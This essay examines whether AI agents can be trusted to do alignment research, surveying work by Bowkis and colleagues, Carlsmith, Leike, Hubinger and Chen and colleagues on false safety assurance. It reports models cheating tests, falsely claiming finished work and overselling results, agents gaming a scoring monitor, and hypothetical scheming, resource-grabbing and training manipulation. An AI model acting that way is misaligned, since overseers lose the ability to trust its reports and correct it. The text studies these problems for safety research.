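Viet Nguyen could reject a paper whose individual findings he accepted, because he had worked on its question and knew what a useful answer would look like. Some AI developers hope to automate alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They hope to give AI systems a question that nobody has answered yet, which is how to make AI safe when it is far more capable than people.

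In a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a way to bootstrap a solution to alignment. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he described the plan as training a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and asking it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. People would first have to align the automated researcher.

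Such a programme could fail even if every paper it produced were correct. Suppose AI agents run a hundred sound experiments on whether a new model lies when someone questions it, but the model's real fault is that it grabs resources when it works alone for weeks. The agents have studied the wrong problem, and checking their papers more carefully wouldn't reveal this, so it may be the hardest kind of failure to oversee.

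### From fuzzy tasks to false assurance

The most detailed argument for this worry comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2.

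Bowkis and colleagues worry about a research programme that fails while everyone involved believes it has succeeded. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would know they had failed.

Their argument starts from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even without being able to define one. A *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

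Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research is full of these tasks, mainly because researchers can't safely measure what they care about. Developers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how much evidence a good result on a proxy provides about what researchers actually want to measure.

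Whole fields have got such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar error, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

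On this account, a safety assessment can go wrong in two ways. In an *output-level* failure, a single piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. In an *aggregation-level* failure, each piece is correct, including about its own uncertainty, but people combine the pieces badly. A footnote adds the task of steering research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

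At first, people would do most of this steering by setting the targets while agents ran the experiments, though the agents would still make many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for. Later, the agents would propose whole approaches and invent the measures of success, and people would act more like a funding body. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect every study that tried to improve the score.

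### An illustration with ten studies

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is safe but may all share an assumption, for instance about which theory best explains how AI agents behave. The numbers here are invented, because Bowkis and colleagues give none.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is unsafe. Each study always clears a safe model and clears an unsafe one half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten will clear an unsafe model with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten clean results, the chance that the model is unsafe is

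(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all clear the model, whether or not it is safe. All ten then clear an unsafe model with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101. The same calculation gives a risk of about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher than before, even though nobody made a mistake within any of the studies.

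| Studies, all clearing the model | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Doubling the number of studies from ten to twenty barely reduces the risk if they all share the assumption. Adding one study that doesn't depend on it would halve the risk to about 1.2 percent, even if that study is no better than the others at catching unsafe models. A programme director who knew this would stop funding studies that share the assumption. But she would see little sign of the problem in the clean results, which raise the chance that the assumption is false only from 10 to about 12 percent.

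The answer also depends heavily on the 10 percent chance of a false assumption. If that chance is 1 percent instead, the risk falls to about 0.3 percent. Nobody can calculate the chance from the ten papers, and estimating it is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal the problem either. Suppose studies A and B each go wrong half the time, independently, and study C goes wrong exactly when A and B are both wrong or both right. Any two of the three are independent, yet all three go wrong together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. The dependence between studies' errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

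A plan with many generations of agents runs the risk again with each generation. If each generation had a 2.5 percent chance of being unsafe and the risks were independent, ten generations would have about a 22 percent chance of including at least one unsafe model. That chance would be lower if the same false assumption made several generations unsafe, but the failures would then occur together.

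An agent could reduce the problem by picking a few important papers for people to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Skepthical had a similar weakness when it chose which citations to check.

### Why the errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, some stronger than others, to expect errors in automated research to be harder to find.

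The most convincing reason to expect reviewers to miss errors is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the judges miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers can spot 50 of them. If training removes 45 of those 50, the model's work is better, but reviewers can now spot only 5 of the remaining 55. Their detection rate has dropped from 50 to about 9 percent, yet their reviews look more reassuring because they find fewer errors.

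Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but the effect is probably weaker because nobody can retrain a person thousands of times on reviewers' verdicts.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would then know it was being tested for scheming. Once a reviewer has seen this mistake, they can add file names to a checklist, so unfamiliar mistakes are a problem mainly until someone finds the first of each kind.

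Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to make the same errors, which is consistent with the strong correlations between leading models' judgments when they act as judges. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read. Solutions for superintelligence may also depend on arguments no human can follow. Developers could refuse to rely on such arguments, but they might then have to do without a solution that works.

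Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment comparing hidden errors in human and automated research, but they cite cases of current models misrepresenting their own work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that models often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These cases show that AI systems can produce misleading research, but because people noticed them, they are weak evidence about errors people would miss.

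Training agents to do better on these tasks has the same problem. Developers could train an agent on a task they can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design good honesty tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Breaking a task into smaller questions, as in debate, helps only if people can judge the smaller questions better than the whole. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to do this when the answers are correlated probabilities.

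### Which alignment research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a good deal of alignment research. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improved | Make a model cheat less often on a test |
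| Normal science | Test hypotheses against data, or check the mathematics | Find out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Develop an overall strategy for building a safe superintelligence |

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when no experiment or formal proof can settle it by the time people need to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual, however deep its ideas, because physicists could test its predictions. People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements last for generations. Carlsmith is therefore most worried about automating conceptual alignment research.

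His solution is to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how everything else is evaluated. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Thousands of automated researchers could run a huge number of such tests.

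Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. He accepts that showing such an AI to be safe is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment. Bowkis and colleagues would say that systematic errors enter at this step. They and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether people can do enough of the hard tasks themselves before handing over the rest, and less about which tasks are hard.

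A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspects that research to make AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. The reader argues that capabilities research eventually faces objective tests, such as how much money the AI earns, and a company that gets it wrong can try again, whereas alignment research relies on human judgement alone, which may be faulty. If the reader is right, working harder on automated alignment research would not remove the difference.

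### Research taste

Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic in January 2026 than he had ever been. His *Alignment is not solved* reports that simple fixes worked surprisingly well and that models became much better aligned during 2025 by the best available measure, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of the year on them.

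He calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, but thinks people can avoid much of the difficulty by making progress measurable. One measure, performance gap recovered, applies when a weaker model supervises a stronger one. It is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that the strong model closes under weak supervision. If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model could score 80 but scores 75 under weak supervision, the strong model has recovered three quarters of the gap.

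Good researchers also have what Leike calls taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. He suggests that agents without it could try lots of things, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones many times. If all else fails, people can make these decisions themselves, since the decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

The share of time a decision takes is a poor guide to its consequences, though. The charity's planners may have chosen tutoring in one afternoon, and everything they did afterwards depended on that choice. Replication protects against lucky results, but not against a false assumption shared by the original study and the replication. Filtering findings also takes taste, although it may take less than coming up with them.

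Leike's best argument is that a human-level automated researcher would do work that people understand. Alignment is his team's field, so they could read what the agents produce and notice if it went wrong. This would probably catch many poor choices of direction, but it works less well when the experts share the mistake or disagree with one another. Carlsmith notes that they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. In a retrospective comment on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, one of its co-authors says that most current alignment research still misunderstands the main difficulties. Checking papers for errors can't settle whether that is true, but if it is, human researchers are already going in the wrong direction, and automation would take them further along it.

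A reply to Leike's post adds that an agent makes fuzzy judgements throughout its work, even when choosing which results to plot and which patterns to mention. People can't pick out these judgements for checking if they don't know where the agent made them.

### Oversight of systems smarter than people

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but doubts that this is much evidence about the hard part of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes that part as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved, she can correct the model and try again. If the system is smarter than she is, she may not be able to tell whether it misbehaved.

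Hubinger says that people have not really faced this problem yet. They sometimes need AI help to read a long record, but only because of its length. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to recognise, often because they wrote down their bad reasons. On his view, then, the success of today's oversight is evidence about an easier problem.

Hubinger still thinks that automating alignment research is a very good plan, provided that people keep working on the hard problems themselves. Otherwise they won't know what they are building the automated researcher to do or be able to tell it how well it is doing. People who stop working on a question gradually lose the ability to judge answers to it, perhaps just when they start to need that ability.

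### Automated researchers with a fixed target

The best evidence for the optimists is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

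For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

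The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In test conversations of one to five turns with an AI auditor, the improved models did better on almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

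Then they gave the agents in 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let the agents in 30 others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that current agents don't need an expert to pick their starting point on problems like these. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the agents given one could abandon it after a fair try, and both groups had read the same survey of human research.

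A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. The cheating was mostly crude, with agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

In an early study of a more realistic case, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, while the released version scored 72 percent. This resembles one step in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which a weaker AI helps align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

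### When the target is in doubt

Human guidance made no difference to how the agents pursued their targets, but people had already chosen those targets, the benchmarks and the tests of general ability. In terms of the charity example, the agents were good at finding ways to teach but didn't have to ask whether teaching was the problem. *Tampered ML* also set the research question in advance.

One of the additional tests is more relevant to research direction. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their methods did not generalise. So an agent can make real progress on a measure that is too narrow, and people can discover this with another measure that doesn't share the weakness. This supports the main lesson of the ten-study illustration. It also supports Leike's approach to some extent, because a varied set of measures protected the agents from a mistake they couldn't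 have detected using one benchmark.

The agents also tended to work on the same ideas. In the runs on flattery, 98 percent of the methods had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, and 95 percent of the methods for reducing power-seeking trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This didn't obviously hurt the scores. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods in two extra runs, the winning method did much better in the audit on power-seeking and worse on flattery. An overseer who wants broad enough research may have to require variety even when the scores show no problem.

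Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare and nobody has built a benchmark for it. *Benchmarking real work* gives a further reason for caution: tasks with clear scores are easier to put in a benchmark and to train on, so benchmarks tend to overstate how well models do on everything else.

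The experiment is good evidence that agents can improve a measure that people have chosen well, but very little evidence that agents can choose a good measure themselves. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had more freedom and did much worse.

### Is it the hardest failure to oversee?

So far, there are only arguments for the claim that a wrong direction is the hardest failure to oversee. Bowkis and colleagues don't rank it above the other failures. They focus mostly on measurement and aggregation, and they leave out deliberate sabotage, which could be harder to detect because the agent would be trying to hide it. Dishonest debaters have also built arguments with one false step that even a capable opponent couldn't find.

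The Kirgis study provides some evidence against the claim, since both experts saw that the agents had chosen poor directions, and an AI reviewer raised several of the same objections. But the experts already had their own answers to the questions. A wrong direction is probably much harder to notice when the overseers don't know the answer or have made the same assumption as the agents.

Researchers would have to compare how often overseers catch each kind of failure to show which is hardest to catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them, to see whether they notice, though its author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code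 from a finished project and seeing how well the agents continue it. This would test the agents' choice of direction against one whose outcome people already know.

A more direct test could use a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous habit. One group of overseers would decide whether to deploy the model after reading a large set of correct studies of it, none of which measured the habit. A second group would make the same decision after reading studies that measured the habit but contained a planted error. If the first group approved the model more often, that would be the first real evidence that a wrong research direction is harder to catch than a wrong result. The test would probably still be easier than the real task, because its designers would have to choose a habit that somebody had already thought of.
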